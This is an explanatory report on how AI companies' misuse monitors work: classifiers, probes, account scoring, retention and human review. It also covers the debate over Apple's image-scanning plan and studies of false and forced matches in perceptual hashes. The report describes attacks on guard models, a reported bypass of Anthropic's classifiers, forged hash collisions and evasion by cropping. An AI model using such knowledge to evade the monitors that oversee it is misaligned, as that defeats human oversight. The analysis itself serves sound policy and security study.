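# Risks created by AI misuse monitors that must process the dangerous material they police

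## What AI misuse monitors do and what they must handle

AI misuse monitors are the systems AI companies use to look for forbidden uses of their products, such as fraud, hacking, weapons development and the sexual exploitation of children. Most of a monitor is software that checks what people type and upload, the AI model's answers and how each account is used over time. Human reviewers examine some of what the software flags. Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) have each described how they screen live traffic, and *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, compares their descriptions.

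An AI misuse monitor must process every message to find the dangerous ones, and almost all the others are ordinary. It needs examples, a description or a list of dangerous material to recognise it, and records to notice patterns that unfold over weeks. These requirements create risk because they tend to bring private conversations and harmful content together in one place.

Companies accept this because the misuse is real. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned, including those of romance scammers, people posing as law firms and US officials, and an operation to smear Japan's first woman prime minister. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and ask the model to describe it in detail. Without a monitor, the harm would fall on the people in those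 pictures and the targets of those scams. People can also be harmed when monitoring leads to too little action. OpenAI banned the perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge killings in Canada months beforehand but did not tell the police, as O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, has acknowledged.

### One message through the pipeline

A network engineer might paste forty lines of her employer's login code into a chatbot and ask where the weak points are. Her request is routine, but someone planning a break-in might word it the same way. The route described below for her request is a composite, because companies differ in which monitoring stages they run.

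Before the model answers, an input classifier scores her prompt. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category, here harmful or harmless, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens the main AI model's inputs or outputs. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model's usual output as a verdict, safe or unsafe, plus a risk category such as violent crime. The input classifier receives her whole prompt, including her employer's code. When developers connect their own products to OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days. These logs may contain the prompt, the response and the classifier's output.

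Monitors keep checking while the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's design. A very small classifier, called a linear probe, scores the numbers the main model computes as it produces each word. The probe needs almost no extra computation and stores only a running average of its score between words. When that score passes a threshold, a larger classifier scores the question and answer together.

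Anthropic's previous system judged answers on their own, but some answers look harmless until one knows the question. Its replacement takes in more of the conversation at once, scoring the question and answer together. Hired testers achieved 13 serious breaches of the previous system in about 695,000 queries, compared with 2 breaches of the replacement in 226,000. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the replacement had only two breaches, and some of it may be due to the larger model the replacement used to check answers.

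The company ran the finished system alongside real Claude traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. The larger classifier therefore examined roughly 110 exchanges for each one the system would have blocked. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI uses a similar two-stage system against biological misuse, in which a fast classifier identifies the topic and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response.

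The engineer might notice nothing, or the model might stop halfway through answering her. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes a softer intervention. The company can add instructions to the model's prompt during a conversation to steer the reply away from, for example, malware.

The next stage scores the account, because some misuse can't be seen in any single message. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes how the company removed a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke its rules. Anthropic found the accounts with an insights system, which uses language models to group and summarise many conversations so that staff need not read them. OpenAI sorts developers' requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly scores high, OpenAI warns it, and if the requests continue, usually for seven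 days, OpenAI cuts off access. A score can also change later answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company trained the model so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

This stage makes storage hard to avoid. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can spread across sessions and accounts. The company therefore introduced 30-day retention with its Claude Fable 5 model, met resistance from regulated industries, and is now building a version in which business customers hold the logs themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Both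 designs still store conversations, but they change who holds them or limit who can see them. OpenAI also still keeps any image flagged as possible CSAM for manual review.

If an alert on an ordinary consumer account reaches a human reviewer, that person sees much more than the sentence that triggered it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company's reviewers assess the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns of behaviour over time. They need this context because software may detect a signal without identifying the intent behind it. If the engineer had triggered an alert on such an account, a reviewer might have read her employer's code.

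Anthropic also keeps flagged material longer than other chats. When a consumer deletes a chat, the company normally erases it within 30 days. But if its automated systems flag the chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?* The rule as worded requires only the automated flag, not a reviewer's agreement. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also allowed the company to train its safety team's models on flagged conversations, so material caught by one monitor could help train later ones.

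The reviewer can then dismiss the alert, ban the account or escalate the case. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A referral is a company's voluntary report of a user to the authorities. Apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is handled separately because US law requires companies to report it. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house, in the first half of 2026, according to the company's *Trust & transparency*.

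### Matching a list or recognising something new

The pipeline detects material in two ways. Software can match known material, which someone has already identified, against a list. A classifier has to recognise new material because it isn't on any list.

For images, the list usually consists of fingerprints. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that stays the same, or nearly the same, when someone slightly alters the image. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint changes completely if one pixel changes, so it would be trivial to evade. The company computes the fingerprint of each upload and looks for a close match. It doesn't have to store the forbidden pictures, but it must trust whoever compiled the list. OpenAI takes fingerprints from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a non-profit that builds detection tools. OpenAI (2025) also names blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation,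 a British charity.

Matching produced most of the reports in the one breakdown Anthropic has published for 2026. Of the 15,079 reports the company made to the American clearing house between January and June, 12,614 came from matches and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. (The published categories add up to slightly less than the total.) But a list of known pictures can't include one that has just been made, and generative models have made that gap matter more.

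A classifier closes some of the gap, but training one requires examples. When the examples can be text, a company can generate them. Anthropic trains its weapons classifiers on synthetic conversations, which a model generates from a written set of rules about what is allowed. Companies can't do the same for CSAM, because possessing or creating it is a crime in the United States. OpenAI points out that this makes it illegal to test AI models with CSAM, even in simulated form, which limits how companies can test their detectors.

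Either method can run on the company's server or on the user's device. Chatbot monitors run mostly on the server, where the prompt has to go anyway for the model to answer it. With end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the sender and receiver can read a message, so a service that wants to check content has to do it on one of their devices, before encryption or after decryption. Apple's 2021 plan to check photos on iPhones made this approach, called client-side scanning, widely known.

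### Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. A false positive is harmless content, or a harmless person, that the monitor flags, and a false negative is harmful content that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives. How bad that trade-off is depends on the base rate, which is the share of all messages that actually contain what the monitor is meant to detect.

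Suppose a service handles a million messages a day and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 of 100 | 500 | 12% |
| Low | 90 of 100 | 5,000 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold catches 20 more harmful messages but flags 4,500 more harmless ones. Even at the high threshold, where the classifier correctly clears 99.95% of harmless messages, about seven in eight alarms are false because misuse is so rare. If one message in 100 were harmful, the same classifier at the same threshold would be right in more than nine alarms out of ten. A high accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an individual alarm.

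Companies choose different points on this curve. Cunningham and colleagues started from the false alarm rate they could tolerate, and in most of their tests set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. For Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic accepted more false alarms on cybersecurity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably benign, as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones get past. At launch, Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around the safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, like those of the engineer with her login code.

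Anthropic's classifiers have produced false positives on everyday requests, flagging job seekers who asked for help with their own CVs, because CVs contain personal information, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing combat statistics.

Some people lose their accounts wrongly. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one appeal in nine. In the previous half-year, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. None of these figures is an error rate for misuse detection, because the bans include breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries, and most banned users never appeal. But the reversals do show that Anthropic alone mistakenly banned tens of thousands of accounts in the first half of 2026.

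### Three hazards

A monitor can do damage even when it catches what its owner built it to catch. The evidence falls under three hazards.

One risk is that conversation logs, fingerprint lists, training examples and the summaries that insights systems produce can leak. A less obvious risk is that the verdict itself can leak. A classification score that a company keeps for seven years is a record that someone's chat once looked like a violation, whether or not it was one.

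Outsiders can also use the monitor to harm users or the service. Shi and colleagues altered harmless pictures, too faintly for a person to notice, so that guard models rejected them as unsafe. The attack succeeded up to 84% of the time across four guard models. A user who found such a picture online and unknowingly uploaded it would get a refusal, and might also be penalized if the service counts flags against accounts. The researchers assumed full access to the guard model's inner workings, which is realistic for models that anyone can download but much less so for those a company keeps private.

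Another risk is function creep, the extension of a system to purposes beyond the one for which people accepted it. The danger comes from the system's owner or from a government with power over the owner. When Anthropic introduced its insights system, it warned that such a tool could serve "inappropriate monitoring", and it limits who may use the system and what data it keeps. Governments already ask for data that companies hold. OpenAI reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other records and 28 emergency requests. Such requests are not function creep, because they seek existing records through legal channels. An example of function creep would be an order to add political leaflets to a list of abuse images, which the matching software could carry out without any change.

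## Expert analysis of scanning on users' devices

A central issue in the dispute over Apple's 2021 plan to scan people's iPhones for CSAM was the risk that someone could quietly add political pictures to the list of abuse images. Apple never switched the system on, but it published the design in detail, and experts for and against the idea responded at length.

### Apple's plan, step by step

The plan covered only photos that a phone was about to upload to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, so anyone who turned that service off would have avoided the scanning. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), the company wanted to find collections of known CSAM without learning anything about a user's other photos. Apple (2021) also published a threat model, a document that describes how people might abuse a system and what would stop them.

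The phone would first compute a perceptual hash of each photo with NeuralHash, an algorithm Apple designed to withstand cropping, resizing and conversion to black and white. Because the phone did this work, Apple's servers wouldn't have to inspect every photo.

The phone would then compare the fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known CSAM. Because Apple can't legally hold the pictures, it planned to get the fingerprints from child-safety organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Apple would keep a fingerprint only if at least two organisations, working under different governments, had submitted it, so that no single government could add a picture of its own.

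Apple would also encrypt, or "blind", the list so that the phone could compare photos against it without the owner learning what was on it or whether a photo had matched. Otherwise offenders could test their own pictures against the list, a weakness that *Outside Looking In* (2022), a study of content moderation in encrypted services, finds in most forms of client-side scanning. Every iPhone would receive the same list as part of the operating system, and Apple would publish a checksum, a short code computed from the whole list, for users to compare with the one on their own phone. This was meant to stop Apple, or anyone putting pressure on it, from sending one person a different list.

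The phone would store the result of the comparison and a low-resolution copy of the photo in an encrypted "safety voucher", which it would upload with the photo. The phone couldn't determine whether it had recorded a match, and Apple couldn't yet open the voucher.

Apple could open vouchers only once an account passed a threshold, which it expected to set at 30 matches. The system enforced this limit with secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces that reveal nothing about the key until someone has enough of them to rebuild it. Each matching photo would in effect give Apple one piece. Phones would also send dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the matches in accounts below the threshold. Even above the threshold, Apple could open only the vouchers for matching photos.

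The threshold also protected users from errors. When Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's fingerprints, it found 3 false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher, and chose a threshold that kept the chance of wrongly flagging any account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of a million photos would produce one false match on average, and 30 by chance would be almost impossible. This reasoning covers only accidental matches, though, and someone who creates false matches on purpose can send a victim 30 of them.

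Apple therefore added two checks before any report. Its servers would test the low-resolution copies with a different perceptual hash, which a picture made to fool NeuralHash would probably not fool. An Apple employee would then look at the copies. If they showed CSAM, Apple would close the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with the police. This review was also the last defence if someone corrupted the list by adding other material, such as a protest poster, because the employee would see that the picture was not CSAM and would not report it. Apple promised to refuse any request to add other material to the list or to have reviewers report it.

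### Why Apple gave it up

Two weeks after the announcement, a coalition of rights groups wrote to Apple urging it to abandon the plan, which they feared would lead to censorship and harm many children (ACLU, 2021). The digital-rights group EFF delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 (IAPP, *Apple to expand encryption in its cloud backups, halts CSAM rollout*) and dropped it in December 2022.

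Apple gave its fullest explanation the following August, after Sarah Gardner, chief executive of the child-safety group Heat Initiative, asked it to revive the plan. Apple (2023) replied that scanning was "not practically possible to implement without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy" of its users. It argued that scanning would create new weaknesses for data thieves to exploit, and that a system built for one government might have to serve others. It also warned that scanning on other platforms had caught innocent parents who had shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

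The letter named no flaw in the cryptography. *Crypto in Context*, a paper on the social side of cryptographic design, observes that few people questioned the soundness of Apple's security proofs. Apple had changed its mind about whether people could trust the system around those proofs. In 2021 it said outside auditors could confirm that nobody had tampered with the list. In 2023 it asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity, and gave no answer.

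### The argument of *Bugs in our Pockets*

In *Bugs in our Pockets*, fourteen computer scientists and security experts made the most thorough case against scanning on users' devices (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They credit Apple with a major engineering effort by top talent, but conclude that no form of client-side scanning can bring substantial benefits to the police without undue risk to law-abiding people. Their argument has four premises, a mix of technical facts and predictions about institutions.

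One premise, that the scanner searches people whom nobody suspects, is true of any scanner installed on every phone. The researchers point out that democracies partly restrain the police by making searches expensive. In the United States a wiretap cost $119,000 on average in 2020, so investigators have to choose their targets. A scanner on every phone removes that restraint. The researchers therefore classify it as bulk interception, even though software does the searching. They also make the legal and moral judgement that countries that ban bulk interception must ban these scanners too.

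Another premise is that users can't check the list, partly because of the technology and equally because the law bars anyone from publishing the pictures. Apple's checksum would have shown that every phone carried the same list, and an auditor could have confirmed that Apple had combined the organisations' lists correctly, but neither check would have revealed what the pictures show. Abelson and colleagues add that someone could alter a real abuse image so that its fingerprint also matched an unrelated picture, such as a photo of the Tiananmen protests. Even a person who looked at every picture on the list might then find nothing wrong.

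The conclusion depends most on the premise that changing the list changes the purpose of the system. This is hard to dispute technically, since matching software treats all fingerprints alike. But the premise also includes a prediction that governments will demand changes and companies will give in. As evidence, Abelson and colleagues point out that Apple moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. They say that the EU, Britain and Australia already had laws that could force companies to redirect existing scanners. In response to Apple's rule about two governments, they ask what would happen if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together.

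These examples show that Apple has yielded to governments over what it does inside their borders. They are weaker evidence that it would tamper with a list used worldwide, which would also require telling its reviewers to report political pictures. The researchers reply that Apple could stop enforcing its policy in a single country, and could lower the threshold of 30 matches under the same pressure.

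The remaining premise, a technical one, is that attackers can study code that runs on every device. Events soon supported it. An early version of NeuralHash was already present on iPhones, and outsiders reverse-engineered it in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous users had deliberately made pictures that produced matches. Apple had expected such attacks and planned a second hash and human review to counter them. But a scanner on the phone also adds code that may contain bugs, and it gives people close to the victim, such as an abusive partner, new ways to attack.

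After Apple backed away from its scanning plan, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024) kept their conclusion in the journal version of their paper and extended the analysis to a proposed EU law on scanning.

### The case for scanning

The most detailed defence came from two British officials writing in a personal capacity. Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Their paper, *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022), starts from what society loses when companies can no longer see content. In 2021 the UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 industry reports of suspected child sexual abuse material and passed on 20,038 to investigators. Such reports led to more than 6,500 arrests or voluntary police interviews that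 year, and the authorities safeguarded or protected over 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson concede that they can't trace individual reports to convictions. But even if only some of these cases depended on scanning, ending it would leave some children unprotected.

The officials also argue that matching known pictures is very accurate. PhotoDNA, an older perceptual hash that companies run on their servers, produced about one false match in 50 billion in large private tests, in which nobody was trying to fool it. The officials knew of no real attack on such a system in more than a decade of use.

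They say critics who worry about false matches wrongly assume that a match leads straight to the police. At most companies, an employee checks the picture, then NCMEC checks it, and then a national police agency decides what to do. Even if NCMEC were corrupt and had planted a picture on the list, a match would still have to get past the company's own reviewer.

Levy and Robinson take the threat to the list seriously. They think it sensible to assume that at least one person who manages such lists has a sexual interest in children, and they accept that governments might try to add other material. They propose a single list agreed by the world's child-protection charities, with cryptographic proof that nobody has changed it and outside audits of the pictures. The law currently prevents such audits, but they believe governments could fix that fairly easily.

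Their most original point is that the harm depends on whose phone does the scanning. An offender who sends abuse images to another offender has a strong reason to disable the scanner, but a child whom an adult is grooming does not. A language model on the child's phone could recognise the signs of grooming, warn the child and offer to report the conversation, and nothing would leave the phone unless the child agreed. Several objections to Apple's design, which is another form of client-side scanning, don't apply to this one.

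Child-protection campaigners add that victims have privacy too. In her letter to Apple, Gardner wrote that detecting the pictures respects the privacy of the people in them and that Apple's plan could have removed millions of images and videos. She saw the plan as proof that child safety and users' privacy can coexist.

### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides agree on more of the technical facts than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that people can create false matches, that insiders or governments might tamper with a list, and that a determined offender can defeat a scanner on his own phone. They disagree about how often these things would happen and how well the safeguards would work.

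Levy and Robinson cite a decade without a known attack, but this offers limited reassurance about scanning on users' devices because the scanners ran on servers, where attackers couldn't examine the code. Microsoft also releases PhotoDNA only under a non-disclosure agreement. People broke NeuralHash about two weeks after they started looking for it on their phones.

The two papers partly address different kinds of government pressure. The British officials say they know of no law that would let an oppressive government force NCMEC or its British counterpart to add a picture to its list. Abelson and colleagues worry just as much about orders to the company that runs the scanner. Both could be right, because a government could make the company use a second list without altering the first.

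Expert analysis can show that a design permits a particular abuse and whether a proposed safeguard would block it. For example, nobody can learn what a picture shows from its checksum. Analysis can't establish how likely a government is to make a demand, a company is to refuse it, or reviewers are to stay honest under pressure. Apple's system never ran, so nobody knows how many errors it would have made in use or what requests it would have attracted. Its withdrawal doesn't answer those questions, but it shows that Apple came to share much of the critics' judgement. That is some evidence in the critics' favour, because Apple knew the design well, but the company had also faced more than a year of bad publicity.

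Even perfect information would not settle other disagreements. If a scanner never made a mistake and nobody altered its list, it would still search everyone's photos, whether or not they were suspected of a crime. Abelson and colleagues say bulk scanning of private data "crosses a red line". Levy and Robinson think privacy has to be weighed against the harm to children, in the context of a whole service. They cite a survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries by ECPAT, a child-protection network, in which over 75% said that detecting child sexual abuse on a platform mattered at least as much as personal privacy. But the question was about platforms, and people may feel differently about a scanner on their own phone.

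The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. *Bugs in our Pockets* argues that supporters should show a system is safe before anyone installs it on a billion devices. Levy and Robinson ask critics to compare its risks with those of existing server scanners, which society has tolerated for years, and with the harm of detecting nothing.

### Which objections apply to AI chat monitors

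Neither paper discusses AI chat monitors, but both compare scanning on devices with scanning on servers, where chat monitors usually run.

One objection to scanning on phones is that the scanner examines material the company might otherwise be unable to read. This objection mostly doesn't apply to chatbots, because the company's server already has the prompt. Monitoring can still increase exposure if it leads the company to keep the text for longer, as Anthropic does when it retains a flagged chat for up to two years.

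Abelson and colleagues, however, care more about whether people use a computer as a private space than about where it is located. They note that server scanning usually covers material that people share with others, such as links to stored photos. People mostly keep their chats with an AI model to themselves, and many of those chats are more like a diary than a social media post. By that standard, monitoring them is more intrusive than its location on a server suggests.

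A monitor on a server is also harder to attack, because attackers can't take it apart and the operator can watch for suspicious series of queries and cut them off. Abelson and colleagues call this the only real known defence against people who try to extract a model or its training data. The advantage disappears if a company uses a guard model that anyone can download, since attackers then have the full access that Shi and colleagues assumed.

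The objection to searching people without suspicion applies fully to AI chat monitors, which score the messages of everyone they cover without needing a court's approval. Users have at least accepted terms of service that allow the monitoring, and someone who dislikes it can avoid a chatbot more easily than a phone.

The objection that users can't check what the system looks for is stronger for chat monitors. Apple's list was secret but finite, so an auditor with legal permission could, in principle, have looked at every picture on it. A chat monitor's classifier has no such list, and what it flags depends on its training examples and millions of numerical weights. A company can publish its rules about what is allowed, but users can't tell from them what the classifier will flag.

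A company can also change the purpose of a chat monitor more easily than Apple could have changed that of its scanner. Apple would have had to send a new list or new software to every iPhone, where outside researchers could examine the code and compare checksums. Access to the code helps attackers, but it also helps watchdogs detect changes. On a server, a company can retrain a classifier, lower its threshold or apply a stricter version to one group of users without anyone outside seeing the change. Abelson and colleagues warn that the public already sees little of how companies train server scanners, which makes it easier for a government to add new targets. Levy and Robinson propose a cryptographic proof that a classifier hasn't changed, but this would not help much here because it would not reveal what the classifier has learned to flag.

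The accuracy figures that support device scanning don't transfer to chat monitors. Apple measured 3 false matches in 100 million photos, whereas Cunningham and colleagues mostly tested Anthropic's classifiers at a refusal rate of one conversation in a thousand. A refusal is much milder than a report to the police, but a company that treated a classifier's flag like a match with a known picture would accuse many more innocent people.

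Levy and Robinson also reject the idea that AI could replace content scanning by studying only metadata, the records of who contacts whom and when. They examined a Facebook system for finding spammers and fake accounts. It caught half of the abusive accounts, and about 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive. About 5% of all accounts on the platform were abusive. Child abusers are much rarer, so a larger share of the people flagged by a similar system would be innocent. The police couldn't explain such a flag to a judge, and they couldn't clear the person without the content of the conversation.

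Chat monitors usually avoid this problem because a reviewer can read the conversation. OpenAI's planned arrangement for some business customers would partly reintroduce it, because OpenAI's staff would see only the category and severity of an alert. This would keep the customer's text private from them, but they couldn't use the text to recognise a false alarm.

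## Experiments on false matches and leaks in image fingerprints

Levy and Robinson's case for scanning depends partly on how rarely fingerprint matching goes wrong, and Anthropic relies on matching for most of its CSAM reports. Researchers have tested two assumptions behind this reliance: that different-looking pictures almost never share a fingerprint, and that nobody can rebuild a picture from its fingerprint.

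### Forced collisions

A collision occurs when two different-looking pictures have the same fingerprint. It is forced if someone altered a picture to cause it, and natural otherwise. In 2022 Lukas Struppek and colleagues studied forced collisions in NeuralHash, the function Apple designed for its scanning plan. With full access to the function, they gave pictures the fingerprints of quite different-looking ones through changes too slight for a person to notice, according to *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by the KU Leuven cryptographers Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel.

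Someone could use such a picture to incriminate an innocent person. A man with a grudge against a colleague might send her a beach photo whose fingerprint matches that of a listed abuse image. She would see only a beach, and if she saved the photo to a monitored account, the software would record a match. A human reviewer should clear her, but by then a stranger would have seen one of her private pictures, and some services might already have suspended her account.

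Apple planned to keep its list of fingerprints secret so that attackers wouldn't know which ones to imitate. But as the technology blog Educated Guesswork pointed out, anyone who already has a listed picture can compute its fingerprint. The people best placed to frame someone are therefore those who already possess abuse images. Apple also said that outsiders had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, as MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported. The final version never went into service, so nobody could test that defence directly.

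In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tried to force matches for 100 photographs against Microsoft's PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and Meta's publicly released PDQ, without using knowledge of how the functions work. They allowed only slight changes to each photograph and a few thousand attempts, and counted a success only if the two fingerprints were at least 90% identical. Every attempt failed. Earlier researchers had succeeded 83% of the time against PhotoDNA and every time against PDQ, but they had accepted looser matches and more visible changes, and had made hundreds of thousands or even millions of attempts.

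Forging a match is far easier for someone who knows how the fingerprinting system works. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) presents a mathematical description of PhotoDNA that reproduces its fingerprints on a large collection of test images. The paper's attacks use this description to make different images produce identical fingerprints. They take seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates close to 100%. CyberInsider reported that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use. The paper also shows that people can evade detection by changing a listed picture in ways that are hard to see.

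### Faces that collide by accident

Natural collisions can affect people whom nobody is trying to frame. To look for them, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel computed NeuralHash fingerprints for 202,599 celebrity portraits from the public collection CelebA and for pictures without people from another collection, PASS. They chose portraits because faces often appear in both abuse images and the photos on people's phones. They also tested four blurred versions of the portraits, because offenders may blur faces to hide who they are. The experiment required a way to run NeuralHash but no knowledge of its design.

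The pictures without people produced no collisions. Among the unblurred portraits, the first collision appeared after roughly 70,000 pictures (about 2^16), and the whole set contained 12. Heavy blurring raised the total to 270, and in two cases five different portraits shared the same fingerprint.

PhotoDNA's fingerprints are 1,152 bits long, compared with 96 for NeuralHash, so only identical pictures are likely to match exactly. Software instead measures how far apart two fingerprints are and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold. Microsoft hasn't published its threshold, so the researchers tried both ends of a range that Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, had judged a good compromise after independent tests. The first false match appeared after about 2^17 portraits at the stricter end and about 2^14.6 at the looser end.

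| Test on 202,599 portraits | First false match after about | False matches found | Near-identical pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, no blur | 70,000 portraits | 12 | 65% |
| NeuralHash, only the face blurred | 70,000 portraits | 6 | 77% |
| NeuralHash, heavy blur | 3,100 portraits | 270 | 47% |
| PhotoDNA, stricter threshold | 131,000 portraits | 1 | 24% |
| PhotoDNA, looser threshold | 25,000 portraits | 32 | 18% |

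Faces cause more false matches because they make NeuralHash's output less random. Each of its 96 bits should be 1 about half the time, and for pictures without people this was roughly true. For portraits, 30 of the bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and heavy blurring raised that number to 61. Many bits were also correlated with one another. If the bits had been uneven but not correlated, the first collision among unblurred portraits would have come at about 2^43.5 pictures, or 12 trillion. Most of the drop to 70,000 must therefore come from the correlations.

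Roboflow's *neuralhash-collisions* (2021) began a public catalogue of exact natural collisions in NeuralHash within weeks of Apple's announcement, although the researchers describe their own work as the first to demonstrate them. Their new contribution is to measure how often these collisions occur in a common kind of picture.

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions. Microsoft entered discussions with them, and the researchers say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version currently in use. They also tested an updated NeuralHash that Apple had put on Macs without explanation around the end of 2023, a year after it cancelled the scanning plan. Unblurred portraits again produced 12 collisions and heavily blurred ones produced more than 1,000, so the update didn't fix the problem.

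The figures for missed pictures are harder to interpret. The researchers identified at least 4,629 portraits that they thought should share a fingerprint with another portrait, but these included both true copies and separate photographs of someone in almost the same pose. A monitor looking for known pictures doesn't necessarily need to match separate photographs like these. For NeuralHash, the researchers also counted only exact matches, whereas Apple's documents indicate that near matches would have counted too. Accepting near matches would have reduced the misses and increased the false matches.

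Steinebach tested altered copies of the same photographs and got much better results. Within the recommended range of thresholds, PhotoDNA recognised around 99% of pictures after compression or resizing. But when he cropped 19 rows and columns of pixels from pictures 400 pixels long, it recognised none of them at those thresholds. Together, the two studies suggest PhotoDNA is good at finding ordinary recompressed copies but much less reliable once someone has cropped the picture.

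Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that celebrity portraits are a narrow sample. Most show a face from the front, and more than 70% of the people in them are white. The researchers asked organisations that hold CSAM to help test the functions on it, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted the paper. They accept that real abuse images might produce somewhat fewer errors.

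### The birthday estimate

A good 96-bit fingerprint should handle far more than 70,000 portraits before a false match becomes likely. The calculation is the same as in the birthday puzzle, where a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two who share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and any pair might match.

A set of n pictures contains about n²/2 pairs. An ideal fingerprint of k bits has 2^k equally likely values, so any two different pictures have a 1 in 2^k chance of having the same fingerprint. The expected number of these collisions is therefore about n²/2^(k+1), and the first usually appears when n is around 2^(k/2). With 96 bits, that is about 2^48, or 281 trillion, pictures.

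By the same calculation, a fingerprint whose first collision appears after about 2^16 pictures behaves as if it had only about 32 bits. NeuralHash produces 96 bits for every portrait, but portraits differ so little in those bits that most of the length is wasted.

When the first collision appears depends heavily on luck, so the total number of collisions gives a steadier estimate. The 202,599 portraits form about 20.5 billion pairs, of which 12 collided, or roughly one in 1.7 billion. An ideal fingerprint of 30.7 bits would collide at that rate, and 30.7 bits is the figure Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reach for unblurred portraits. By the same method, PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit fingerprints collide about as often as ideal fingerprints of 34 bits at the stricter threshold and 29 bits at the looser one. The figure of 34 is rough because it comes from a single false match.

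The estimate also helps explain why Steinebach found no false matches in the same range of thresholds. In his larger test, he compared 600 randomly chosen photos with a collection of 160,000, about 96 million pairs in all. Even if his varied photos had produced false matches as often as the portraits did at the looser threshold, once in about 640 million pairs, he would probably have found none. He warned that his tests were tiny compared with real use, in which a service might check billions of images a day against a larger list, and that a stricter threshold might be necessary.

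### Matching each other and matching a list

A monitor compares each picture's fingerprint with a fixed list, so two users' pictures that share a fingerprint are flagged only if that fingerprint is on the list. In a large set of pictures, a match between some two of them is much more likely than a match with a particular one, as the birthday puzzle shows. In a group of 23 people, the chance that some two share a birthday is about 50%, but the chance that someone shares yours is only about 6%.

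In the KU Leuven study, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a collection of 100 million portraits, 5.5% would share a NeuralHash fingerprint with a different portrait. For PhotoDNA, they estimate 0.5% at the stricter threshold and 16% at the looser one. They call these percentages false positive rates, but the percentages measure matches within the collection and rise as it grows, because each new portrait could match any of the others. In a monitor, the chance that a given innocent picture matches depends on the length of the list it is checked against, not on how many other pictures people upload.

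A rough calculation still gives a worrying result for a list of about 300,000 images, the figure Steinebach attributes to the Internet Watch Foundation. If those images collided with innocent portraits as often as the celebrity portraits collided with one another, NeuralHash would wrongly match about one portrait in 5,700. A parent with 10,000 photos of faces could expect one or two false matches.

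Apple's own test suggests that most ordinary photos collide with listed pictures far less often than celebrity portraits collide with one another. At the portraits' rate, 100 million photos checked against a list of that length would have produced about 17,500 false matches, but Apple found three. In a separate test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography, Apple found none.

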